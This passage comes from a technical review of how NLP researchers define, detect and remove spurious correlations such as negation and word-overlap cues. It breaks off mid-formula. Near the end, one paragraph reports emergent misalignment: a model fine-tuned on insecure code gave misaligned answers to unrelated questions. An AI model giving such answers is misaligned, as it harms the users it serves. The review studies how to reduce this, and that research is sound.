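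Eisenstein also admits that neither criterion separates the negated verb from the adjective. Both the negation and the adjective can be informative or uninformative, depending on the parameters, and changing either one changes the sentiment. Yet the negation cue in NLI was one of the main reasons researchers began to worry about spurious correlations, and few of them would object to a model that learned what "delicious" means. A dataset builder could make negation uninformative by setting β₊ equal to β₋, but the same kind of adjustment could make the adjective uninformative instead, so choosing which to adjust needs further justification. Eisenstein suggests that this justification might come from looking at many tasks together and preferring models in which each word directly informs only a few labels, but he does not develop the idea.

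The grammar is also difficult to apply to NLI because, in the grammar, the text determines the label. The SNLI workers received the label first and wrote a sentence to fit it, so in that sense the label caused the text. Eisenstein notes that the direction of causation is often debatable and leaves cases where the label causes the text to later work.

### Necessary and sufficient cues

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, propose a way to describe the difference between "pizza" and "not". They ask what would happen to the label if someone changed a cue, and what would happen if someone added it. For a cue x and a label y, they define two probabilities:

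- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example with the cue and the label y would lose that label if something else that fits the context replaced the cue.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an example with neither the cue nor the label y would get that label if someone put the cue in.

A cue's probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) both depend on the rest of the sentence, so the researchers average them over contexts. They define a cue's spuriousness as 1 − PS. They acknowledge that this makes nearly every cue in language spurious to some extent, because some context can almost always override it. In practice, they sort spurious cues by PN into those that are irrelevant to the label (low PN) and those that are necessary but not sufficient for it (high PN).

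A director's name is irrelevant to a review's sentiment. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is positive whoever made the film, and adding his name to a negative review doesn't improve it. Names can matter, as in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the opinion depends on the other film's title, but such cases are rare enough that the average effect is near zero.

A reader may need the word "not" to determine the label, but its presence isn't enough to make a hypothesis a contradiction. In one of the paper's examples, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". With "not" blanked out, a reader can no longer tell what the label is. Adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis such as "There are animals outdoors" produces a contradiction, while adding it to a neutral one usually leaves it neutral.

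Word overlap is also necessary. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Reducing the overlap by changing a word of the hypothesis gives sentences like "The teacher paid the doctor" or "The actor liked the doctor", which the premise does not entail. The label stays the same only if the new word means about the same as the old one, as in "An actor paid the doctor", and a random replacement seldom does. Overlap is not sufficient, however, as many examples in HANS show.

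To check these judgements, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the cue in 20 randomly chosen examples, then labelled the edited examples themselves. The estimated PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for a punctuation mark. With so few examples, the difference between negation and overlap means little, but both are clearly higher than punctuation. Joshi and colleagues did not report estimates of PS.

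PS can understate the risk of relying only on a word that reverses meaning, such as a negation. In Eisenstein's grammar, every positive review without a negation contains a phrase like "was delicious", so adding a negation always makes it negative. The PS of negation for the negative label is therefore 1 and its spuriousness is 0, even though "wasn't disappointing" is positive and a model that treated every negation as negative would misclassify it. Negation is less regular in real text, but the same problem can still occur.

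PN also does not measure how much of an observed correlation is legitimate. Joshi and colleagues point out that a cue can predict the label both because it affects the label and because of how people collected the data, as with negation in NLI. "Not" often makes a hypothesis contradict its premise, but crowdworkers' habits made it more predictive than it would otherwise have been.

To test whether a model relies on an irrelevant cue, researchers can change the cue and check that the prediction stays the same. Changing a necessary cue should change the prediction, so they have to keep the cue and vary the rest of the sentence, which introduces new difficulties. On pairs with high word overlap and no entailment, RoBERTa scored 56.2% in HANS and 93.6% in MNLI. The HANS pairs require understanding constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive, so a low HANS score may partly reflect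 unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

It also complicates comparisons between model sizes. If removing "not" changed a larger model's predictions less than a smaller model's, this would be a sign of worse understanding.

### Balancing and erasing a necessary cue

Two common remedies for a biased dataset are to balance the data and to erase the cue from the model's internal representation of the text. Joshi and colleagues tested both on the large version of RoBERTa, using one irrelevant cue and one necessary cue. They created the irrelevant cue by adding "!!" to a quarter of the examples in MNLI, and 90% of the examples they altered had the neutral label. The necessary cue was word overlap.

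For the balancing experiment, they split the training data into examples with and without the cue and discarded examples until all labels were equally common in each group. They then trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. A model that ignores the cue should do about equally well on both, and this was the result for punctuation. For overlap, models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially when the correct label was entailment, even though overlap had not predicted the label in their training data.

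The researchers argue that performance differs because the two groups require different knowledge. With high overlap, entailment often depends on a synonym, as when "the whole week" becomes "the entire week". With low overlap, it may depend on facts about the world, such as that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. A model that has seen only high-overlap examples has had little chance to learn to handle low-overlap ones, so uneven performance across the groups doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. Balancing can still help when a cue is necessary, because it gives more weight to rare combinations, such as a positive sentence that contains a negation.

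Joshi and colleagues erased cues with iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier to detect a cue from the model's internal representation, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats until no such classifier succeeds. Overlap became hard to detect after about 300 rounds. By then, the model's accuracy had fallen sharply on the examples where overlap points to the wrong label, and less on the data as a whole. When they erased negation, accuracy stayed higher for longer and then dropped suddenly, while erasing the punctuation reduced accuracy only slightly. The representation consists of 1,024 numbers, so 300 rounds may well remove other information besides overlap. Joshi and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy by suggesting that the model stores overlap as part of more complex cues, in which case it would not be surprising if erasing overlap removed other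 information too.

They also measured how easily a linear classifier could recover each cue after ordinary training and after four debiasing methods. Their measure, compression, is how much the model's representations shorten a record of which examples contain the cue. Higher compression means the cue is easier to recover.

| Training method | Word overlap | Negation | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
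| Ordinary training | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Discarding examples to balance the data | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

Product of experts and debiased focal loss reduce what a model learns from examples that a biased model already gets right, and group DRO concentrates on the group of examples with the highest error. No method made overlap or negation harder to recover, and most made them slightly easier. Balancing and group DRO made punctuation much harder to recover, while the other two methods had little effect.

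A synthetic task gives cleaner evidence. Each example is a sequence of ten numbers. In one version, the label depends only on whether the first two numbers match, and the presence of a 2 is an irrelevant cue that the researchers correlate with the label to varying degrees. In the other version, a 2 reverses the label, so the network has to detect it to solve the task, just as a reader has to notice "wasn't" in a perfectly balanced set of reviews. When the researchers weakened the correlation between the 2 and the label, the irrelevant cue became harder to recover from the trained networks, but the necessary cue stayed easy to recover even when it did not predict the label at all.

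Finding a cue in a model's representation is weak evidence that the model uses it as a shortcut. For example, a model must represent negation whether it uses negation correctly or treats every negation as a contradiction.

### Training a classifier to sort words

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, tried to automate part of the judgement. They use a definition close to necessity, in which a word's correlation with a label is genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. "Spielberg" and "wonderful" both predict positive film reviews, but only the correlation for "wonderful" is genuine.

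One study used two sets of reviews (films and Kindle books) and two sets of online posts labelled as toxic or not. For each set, the researchers first trained a simple word-counting classifier and took the 270 to 366 words that influenced it most. For every sentence containing one of these words, they removed the word and searched the data for the most similar context without it. If the matched sentences often have the opposite label, the word probably matters. "It's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive review, matched "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. A phrase about Spielberg's direction matched one about the direction of somebody called Kevin, and both were positive.

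The matches vary in quality, and a bad match is weak evidence about the word. Wang and Culotta therefore combined the average difference in labels with measures of how similar the matched contexts were, and trained a second classifier on these features to predict whether people would call a word spurious or genuine. Two annotators judged the words and agreed on about 96% of them.

Each result below is an area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows results for a classifier trained on words from the other dataset for the same task.

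| Dataset | Labelled words (spurious / genuine) | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 / 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 119 / 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 40 / 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 72 / 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These scores are well above chance but too low to justify deleting words without checking them. They are still respectable because every word in the test strongly predicted the label, so correlation alone did little to separate spurious words from genuine ones. The classifier also transfers between datasets, which suggests it learned something general about how spurious words behave. Many of its errors were on genuine words too rare to have good matches. Weak cues are likely to pose the same problem, since they are often rare too.

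Wang and Culotta then removed words from the original classifiers, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They tested separately on sentences where a spurious word points to the wrong label, such as a negative sentence with "Spielberg" in it, and on sentences where it points to the right one. On the misleading sentences, the score rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and up to 30 for Kindle reviews. On the others, it fell by about 20 points. Sentences where the spurious word pointed to the right label were more common, so overall performance gradually declined, and an ordinary test set would have shown only that decline.

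The method needs a person to judge a few hundred words as either spurious or genuine, and then extends those judgments to other words. This two-way split suits "Spielberg" better than "not". *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) instead estimates how much each word really affects the label and trains the classifier to give the word that much influence. A word like "not" could then keep its legitimate effect and lose the excess that comes from annotators' habits. The developer can still set a word's effect to zero for fairness, whatever the estimate is.

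### Default associations

An association may be worth learning even if it often fails. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that people leave most of what they mean unstated and that readers fill the gaps with defaults. They consider using these defaults, when the context doesn't indicate otherwise, a central part of understanding language. For example, a reader asked who the president of the United States is assumes the question is about the present and the real world, although the answer would be different for 2019 or for the television series *The West Wing*. Similarly, most people are happy to receive a gift, though some gifts are unwelcome. Balancing a dataset until "gift" no longer predicts happiness would prevent a model from learning something true and useful.

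This is a reply to the statistical argument and to part of the causal one. A correlation shouldn't be removed just because some context can override it, since a competent reader also relies on it until that happens. But the reader has to notice when the context overrides the correlation, and models often fail to do so. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a fine-tuned RoBERTa the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for explaining the prediction each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer a model that abstains or asks for clarification in such a case. This is in slight tension with their defence of defaults, and they leave open how a model should know when a guess is reasonable.

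They make an exception for social biases. Professions are correlated with gender and race in text, and a model could use those associations as defaults, just as it uses the one between gifts and happiness. They support discouraging the model from learning these associations, particularly in products such as translation systems and in automated financial decisions, because of the harm to the people concerned. A social association may be just as accurate on average as one they would keep. The two differ in how much harm their errors do and to whom, which dataset statistics don't measure.

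Researchers who study spurious correlations mostly reason in this practical way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 defined "spurious" in causal terms. The more common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it would not hold on new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could cause social harm (28%) or was not one a human would use (18%). A paper could count toward more than one reason.

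The reasons for calling a cue spurious can conflict. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it is stable and could help someone predict the tides. They conclude that whether a correlation is spurious usually depends on what the developer intended, and rarely on the data alone. That seems right for choosing which cues to remove, but once the developer has fixed the task, whether a cue affects the label or holds in a new dataset is a matter of fact.

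### Judging cues that nobody has named

Researchers can decide how much a model should rely on a known cue before they test for it. For example, they decided that word overlap should not be enough for entailment, then built HANS to test whether models rely on it. With unknown biases, they have to judge the cues after finding them. A detection method returns cues that predict the label or influence the model, and in sentiment classification these will include "wonderful" along with "Spielberg". Somebody must then decide whether the label should depend on each cue, and whether the model relies on it too much.

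Researchers can partly test whether a cue is harmful by changing it in a sample of examples, having people label the results, and comparing any change in the true labels with the change in the model's predictions. If the predictions change and the labels don't, the cue is harmful in Eisenstein's sense. Human labelling is expensive, which is one reason researchers have begun to use language models for this judgement.

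*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects a classifier's internal features and switches off those unrelated to the task. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a small number of active features. In the automated version, a language model decides which influential features are unrelated to the intended concept. For example, gender features are unrelated when a classifier should infer people's professions from their biographies. *SAEBench* (2025) later selected the features using a classifier trained to detect the unwanted signal, such as gender, to avoid the language model's cost and possible biases. This is a sensible way to compare autoencoders, but it only works if someone already knows what the unwanted signal is.

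In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model proposes cues that are not logically necessary for the task, and statistical and causal tests then identify which of them a classifier exploits. *RewardExplainer* (2026) takes a similar approach to reward models, which score the answers of chat models during training. It generates explanations of why a reward model scores one answer above another and filters them with counterfactual tests. It identified six candidate biases from 50 pairs of answers, and training against such biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias.

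Other researchers let a person decide which cues are legitimate. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compare the preferred and rejected answers in the data used to train chat models and list the concepts that separate them, and the user chooses which of these the model may learn.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that comes closest to removing a cue without specifying it in advance. The method fine-tunes a model once, finds the single direction that dominates the weight change at each adapted point in the model, and then repeats the fine-tuning while blocking changes in those directions. This preserves whatever the model had already learned about the cue and only prevents a new dependence on it. In one experiment, a small model was trained on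 financial advice from Reddit, with 70% of the posts leaning politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while the modified version raised it to 0.397.

The method assumes that the unwanted signal is uniform across the examples and surprising to the pretrained model, while the task itself is varied. This is plausible for a political slant or a consistent persona, but less so for a hundred weak word cues with different sources, which would not produce one dominant direction. A surprising signal is also not always harmful, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise users to inspect the directions and apply "domain-informed judgment" before removing them.

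Neither people nor language models can easily judge the weakest cues one at a time. For example, the slight link between "to" and the neutral label in SNLI probably comes in part from purpose clauses. If the premise says only that two dogs are running, then "Two dogs are running to catch a stick" is neutral because of the purpose clause. Without that clause, the premise would entail the sentence, so a good model should notice it. But the workers had a habit of adding purposes, so the clause predicts the label better in SNLI than it would elsewhere. If a detector found that a larger model gives more weight to "to", the model could have understood purpose clauses or learned the workers' habit.

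## Finding unlabelled biases with weak and shallow models

Researchers can also look for biased examples instead of biased words. If a model too limited to do a task still gets an example right with high confidence, the example probably contains a cue that gives away the label. Researchers don't have to identify the cue to find these examples. A full-sized model can then learn mainly from the examples the limited model gets wrong.

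This approach assumes that dataset biases are easier to learn than the task, so a limited model learns them first. The best-known cues fit this assumption, since a model can detect "not" or count shared words without understanding either sentence. Adversarial filtering, which discards the examples a model classifies easily, relies on the same assumption.

In 2020, three groups used a weak model as a bias detector to train language models without specifying the bias. Utama and colleagues weakened the detector by limiting its training data, while the other two groups limited its size.

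### A copy trained on 2,000 examples

Utama and colleagues first tested the assumption with a planted cue. They added a digit to the hypothesis in 30% of the MNLI training examples, using 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. The digit matched the true label in 60% to 90% of these examples, depending on the version of the dataset. During training, they tested BERT on one set where the digit always matched the label and another where it never did. Early on, accuracy rose to 100% on the first set and fell to almost 0% on the second. BERT had learned to predict the label from the digit before it learned much about inference, though few natural cues are that simple.

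Their debiasing method has three steps:

1. Train a copy of the main model on a small random sample. For MNLI, this was 2,000 examples, which the copy saw three times.
2. Run the copy on the rest of the training data and record p, the probability it gives to the correct label of each example.
3. Train the main model so that it learns less from examples with a high p.

The repeated passes make the copy confident. After one pass over 5,000 examples, most of its predictions had a probability of only about 0.4, barely above the 0.33 of a random guess. Without using the challenge sets, the researchers chose settings that gave the copy 60% to 70% accuracy on unseen training examples and a probability above 0.9 for most of its predictions.

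The simplest version of step 3 multiplies each example's loss by 1 − p. If the copy gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the example has a weight of 0.05, and if the probability is 0.02, the weight is 0.98. Utama and colleagues also tried a product of experts and confidence regularisation. In confidence regularisation, the main model learns to match the outputs of a normally trained model, which are first made less confident for examples with a high p.

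An example that contains a cue can still teach something about the task, so reducing its weight wastes data. Utama and colleagues therefore use annealing to gradually restore some of the weight. They raise the copy's probabilities to a power α, which falls from 1 to 0.8 during training, and rescale them to sum to 1. If the copy gives the three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the first label is correct, p falls from 0.90 to about 0.83 by the end of training and the example's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.17. When the researchers let α fall to 0 on a paraphrase task, the main model returned to its shortcuts and the improvement on the challenge set disappeared, even though the biased examples regained their full weight only at the end of training.

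BERT scored 61.5% on HANS with ordinary training and between 66.8% and 69.7% with the new method, depending on the version. Earlier methods that explicitly targeted word overlap had reached 67.9% to 69.2%, so leaving the cue unnamed barely reduced accuracy. Most versions lowered accuracy on MNLI. The product of experts reduced it from 84.5% to 80.7%, or to 81.9% with annealing.

The researchers trained ten copies on different samples to check that they find the same biases. The copies scored 79% to 85% on examples that a simple overlap model could solve and 56% to 59% on the rest. When the examples were split by whether a hypothesis-only model could solve them, the copies scored 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%. (One further run failed to learn anything.) The copies therefore found both known cues consistently, but they also scored well above the 33% expected by chance on the examples that each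 simple model got wrong. They had learned other cues or part of the task, and the method reduces the weight of both.

### A small model in a product of experts

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained a smaller detector on all the data. Their weak learner was TinyBERT, a pretrained model with about 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the main BERT model. After fine-tuning on MNLI, TinyBERT reached 67% accuracy, compared with 84% for BERT.

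The researchers examined 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, the hypothesis contained a negation and TinyBERT predicted contradiction. In another 43%, the two sentences shared at least five words and it predicted entailment. These two cues, the best known, account for most of its confident errors. They sorted the errors using cues from earlier papers, so this analysis was unlikely to reveal new ones. They did notice that TinyBERT often predicted contradiction when the hypothesis contained negative words such as "dull" or "boring", but they left this to later work.

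They then trained BERT in a product of experts. Each model produces a logit for each label, a score that a standard formula turns into a probability. During training, they added the two models' logits, computed the loss from the combined prediction and updated only BERT. At test time they used BERT alone.

The effect is easiest to see with two labels. Let m be the main model's logit for the positive label and w the weak learner's. For a positive example, the loss is

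L = −(m + w) + log(1 + exp(m + w)),

and its gradient with respect to m is σ(m + w) − 1, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns a logit into a probability. A negative gradient means that training raises m, and a larger value means a stronger push.

| Weak learner's logit | Its probability for the correct label | Gradient when m = 0 | Gradient when m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 98.2% | −0.018 | −0.0001 |
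| 0 | 50% | −0.5 | −0.007 |
| −4 | 1.8% | −0.98 | −0.27 |

When the main model is undecided (m = 0), an example that the weak learner gets confidently wrong produces a gradient about 55 times as large as one that the weak learner gets confidently right. If the weak learner is undecided too, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training. The last column shows that an example the weak learner gets confidently wrong keeps training the main model even after the main model gives the correct label more than 99% probability.

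A product of experts also differs from simple reweighting when the main model is wrong. If w = +4 and m = −4, the logits cancel and the gradient is −0.5, so the main model still learns from the example. Reweighting would give the example a weight of about 0.018 and leave the error almost uncorrected.

On HANS, the method raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 26.7% to 56.4%, while accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98.1% to 81.1%. Overall accuracy therefore rose only from 62.4% to 68.8%, and part of the gain on non-entailed pairs came from predicting entailment less often. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. Adding some of the ordinary loss brought MNLI accuracy back up to 83.3% but reduced accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs to 41.4%.

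The method also needs training examples in which the cue gives the wrong answer. Sanh and colleagues added a digit representing a label to 20,000 MNLI examples and varied how often that label was correct. When it was correct in at least 60% of them, the product of experts performed better than ordinary training. As the share approached 100%, the performance of the product of experts fell too, because there were hardly any examples left that the weak learner got wrong by relying on the digit.

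### Training both models together

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, first trained a smaller model, froze it and then trained the larger one alongside it. This always worked poorly, and accuracy sometimes fell close to chance. They had chosen fairly strong small models to catch a wide range of biases, and these had probably also learned much of the task. They therefore trained both models at the same time.

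The main part of the loss depends on the two models' combined prediction. A smaller part, with a weight of 0.2, depends on the small model's own prediction and encourages that model to learn the simple patterns. The large model can then mainly learn the complicated ones. The researchers use only the large model at test time.

Without a further constraint, the two models could share a cue. Suppose that, in a task with two equally common labels, a negation makes contradiction nine times as likely as the alternative. Each model could contribute odds of 3 to 1, and the product would be right, but the large model would still rely partly on negation. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues fit a small classifier on top of each model so that each model's own prediction is as accurate as possible. If both models now detect the negation, each gives odds of 9 to 1 and the product is 81 to 1. The combined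 prediction is overconfident, which keeps the loss higher until one model stops using the cue. The same penalty applies to any information the models share, so it pushes their features towards conditional independence, meaning that once the label is known, one model's features reveal nothing about the other's.

For NLI, the small model mainly used individual words and the large one was BERT. The method raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS, and from 75.6% to 77.6% on the MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. It lowered ordinary MNLI accuracy by one point. Removing the independence constraint barely changed these results. The constraint helped much more in a test where models answer questions about images and the most common answers change between training and testing. The full method raised accuracy on that test from 57.7% to 66.1%, while the version without the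 constraint scored 37.3%.

Simple patterns can also be useful for part of a task. The answer to a question that begins with "How many" should be a number, and a model can predict this without the image. Clark and colleagues therefore used the small model to rule out answers to which it assigned extremely low probability, which raised accuracy on the image questions further, to 68.4%.

### What a stronger detector learns

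A developer might try a larger weak learner to find biases that TinyBERT misses. Sanh and colleagues tested weak learners of up to 41.4 million parameters. With the largest, the main model scored 28% on MNLI, which is below chance. On HANS, it scored 97% on the non-entailed pairs but only 3% on the entailed pairs, so its overall score was 50%, no better than answering "not entailed" every time.

The larger weak learner had learned the task itself. It predicted most of the training examples correctly and with high confidence, so the main model learned little from them. The strong gradients came from the few examples that the weak learner got wrong, and the main model learned to give different answers from the weak learner even where the weak learner was right.

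Some of those errors may also come from wrong labels. Sanh and colleagues found that the examples their weak learner got confidently wrong overlap with a "hard-to-learn" group from earlier work, which contains many mislabelled examples. As a detector improves, wrong labels probably account for a growing share of its apparent errors, and the method trains the main model to fit them.

Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) had a similar problem in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, which used a detector built on the third of BERT's twelve layers. One MNLI example pairs "well his knees were bothering him yeah" with "He was in tip-top condition", which contradict each other although neither contains an obvious cue. The detector gave the correct label a probability of 0.77, so it had learned more than surface cues. The researchers then kept the detector on easier examples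 by reducing the weight of those the main model had not yet learned, and the probability fell to 0. BERT scored 71.2% on HANS with this reweighting and 64.6% without it.

A weak learner cannot detect a cue that only a large model can learn. If the main model recognises an annotator's style but the weak learner doesn't, the weak learner's logit will not reflect the style, and the main model will get the ordinary gradient for it, as in the w = 0 row of the table. A stronger detector might learn the style, but if that takes about as much capacity as recognising a paraphrase, it will learn to recognise paraphrases too, and we cannot tell from its confidence which of the two it used.

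Clark and colleagues expected complicated biases to matter less because models are less likely to learn them. This is reasonable for a model of a given size, but under the substitution hypothesis it may not hold for larger models. Removing the easy cues could even make a model rely more on hidden ones.

Detectors trained on little data also miss cues that are weakly linked to the label. A word that occurs 10,000 times in the 392,000 training examples of MNLI will occur about 51 times in a sample of 2,000. If its true skew toward a label is two percentage points, chance variation in the sample will typically be more than three times as large. A copy trained on 2,000 examples therefore has almost no chance of learning this cue reliably, though the full model could. TinyBERT is trained on enough data to learn it but lacks the capacity for complicated cues, so the two detectors miss different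 kinds of subtle bias.

### Whether models learn biases first

Even a cue that a small model can learn may not be the first thing it learns. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which an idealised network initially learns a spurious feature faster than the core feature that determines the label:

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. To meet the condition, a spurious feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time needs to be only slightly stronger than the core feature, but one that agrees 55% of the time, like the weak cues in the earlier majority-vote example, has to be more than ten times as strong. The condition is plausible for "nobody" in SNLI but not for "to".

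Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, used artificial data to test when networks learn core and spurious features. Each example was a string of +1s and −1s. One function of the string (the core feature) determined the label, and a simpler function of other positions (the spurious feature) agreed with the label most of the time. When both functions had a layered structure, in which learning the simple parts helps with the harder ones, the networks learned both features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues consider this structure closer to real data than functions that a network has to learn all at once. They show that debiasing methods that rely on a clear early phase of shortcut learning can fail completely when networks learn both features together, and they include work by Utama and colleagues among those methods.

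The networks in these experiments were tiny compared with language models, so the results do not show how often this happens in text. But they mean researchers have to check the order of learning for each kind of bias. Utama and colleagues checked it for the planted digit and found that their copies relied on overlap and negation, but this check is impossible for a cue that researchers cannot identify.

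### Testing on biases that are already known

These methods are proposed for unknown biases, but their main tests are for known ones. A high score on HANS shows that a detector found word overlap without being told to look for it, but not what else it found.

The table compares the main results for BERT. *IBADR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a detector trained on 2,000 examples to score the training data, then trained GPT-2 to write new examples with low bias scores.

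| Method | MNLI, ordinary → debiased | HANS, ordinary → debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues, reweighting with annealing | 84.5% → 82.3% | 61.5% → 69.7% |
| Sanh and colleagues, product of experts | 84.5% → 81.4% | 62.4% → 68.8% |
| Clark and colleagues, joint training | 84.3% → 83.3% | 61.0% → 64.4% |
| Ghaddar and colleagues, detector on BERT's third layer | 84.5% → 83.2% | 62.4% → 71.2% |
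| Wang and colleagues, generated examples | 83.9% → 85.2% | 61.2% → 71.7% |

Wang and colleagues' method is the only one in the table that did not lower accuracy on MNLI, but it also increased the training data from 393,000 examples to about a million. Extra data alone does not explain the improvement on HANS, because BERT reached only 63.1% when examples were generated without the bias scores.

Their detector consistently gave low bias scores to pairs in which one sentence simply negates the other with "not". When the researchers asked GPT-2 for the least biased examples, it produced many such pairs, and they had to vary the requests and retrain the detector to get more diverse ones. A detector's mistakes can therefore add a new pattern to data meant to remove the old ones.

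Testing on other datasets gives some evidence about biases beyond word overlap. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on four other inference datasets. Their confidence regularisation method improved accuracy on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, whereas a version aimed only at word overlap improved accuracy on two and slightly reduced it on the other two. Sanh and colleagues trained on SNLI, and their product-of-experts method raised accuracy on a set of science questions from 69.7% to 74.1% but lowered it on a general diagnostic set from 55.3% to 49.3%. The test datasets differ from the training sets in topic and grammar as well as in their biases, so these changes in accuracy can't be attributed to unknown biases alone.

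Some methods also use information about the test to choose their settings. Clark and colleagues used examples from the challenge distributions to help set the weight on the small model's loss, and Ghaddar and colleagues tuned their settings on the challenge sets themselves. Both tried to limit the problem by using the same settings for all tasks. According to *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), many methods that nominally need no bias labels still use them for validation or tuning. A developer facing an unknown bias would not have those labels.

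### What inputs and labels cannot reveal

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that better detectors alone cannot solve the problem. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, so that its relationship with the label stays the same across environments, such as different places, times or groups of annotators, while a spurious feature's relationship with the label can change. If a dataset mixes several environments without marking them, the inputs and labels alone are not enough to identify which features are invariant.

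Their example has two features, which can be the shape and colour of a digit in an image. Two different processes could have produced the data, each with two equally large environments:

| Process and environment | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is invariant, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Shape is invariant, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Colour is invariant, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
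| Colour is invariant, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either process, environments mixed | 75% | 85% |

Both processes produce the same distribution of mixed data. Shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of examples, only shape matches in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. No algorithm can use these data to tell which process produced them, however many examples are collected. If the environments were marked, one could see which feature has a stable relationship with the label.

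Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested several methods after changing the environment so that the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Training method | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from a shallow network's errors | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Inferring the environments from a biased model | 67.2% | 17.8% |
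| Using the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The two methods that try to avoid using environment labels each work on only one of the two datasets, because each has a built-in assumption about which feature is spurious, and that assumption is correct only for the dataset where the method works.

Under the general theorem, for any mixed dataset in which a spurious feature is related to the label, another process with different invariant features would produce the same data. Lin and colleagues list Sanh and colleagues' method among those that need a further assumption, namely that the first model relies mainly on spurious features. The assumption may well be true of MNLI, but the training data cannot confirm it.

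The missing information has to come from elsewhere. Lin and colleagues use records of when or where each example was collected, and for crowdsourced text, the annotator's identity could be used in a similar way. People can also supply the information from domain knowledge, which Eisenstein considers necessary for calling a correlation spurious. A pretrained model may supply some of that knowledge too, because it has learned from a great deal of other text. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it concerns only what can be learned from the inputs and labels.

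### Tests of discovery without bias labels since 2025

Image classification gives a rough idea of how much bias labels help. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that identifies and corrects biases without labels or retraining. On Waterbirds, where the background predicts the type of bird, the method raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 45.9% to 63.8%. Methods that use bias labels and retrain at least part of the model reach 86.7% to 92.9%. Some of this gap comes from retraining and larger networks, so the labels help less than the gap suggests.

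For language models, the strongest result comes from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, whose method blocks the dominant direction of weight change during fine-tuning. They tested it on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. After fine-tuning on insecure code, a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 59.1% of general questions, or 4.0% excluding incoherent answers. Their method reduced both figures to zero. The model still wrote vulnerable code, which was the intended task, in 92.3% of cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. When they instead used labelled answers to find the direction, 9.8% of answers were misaligned after two passes through the data.

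Gilligan-Lee and colleagues get around the impossibility result through their assumption of a uniform and surprising signal. They prove that the direction they find then matches the true one with an error of at most about

2‖μ‖ / (a√r),

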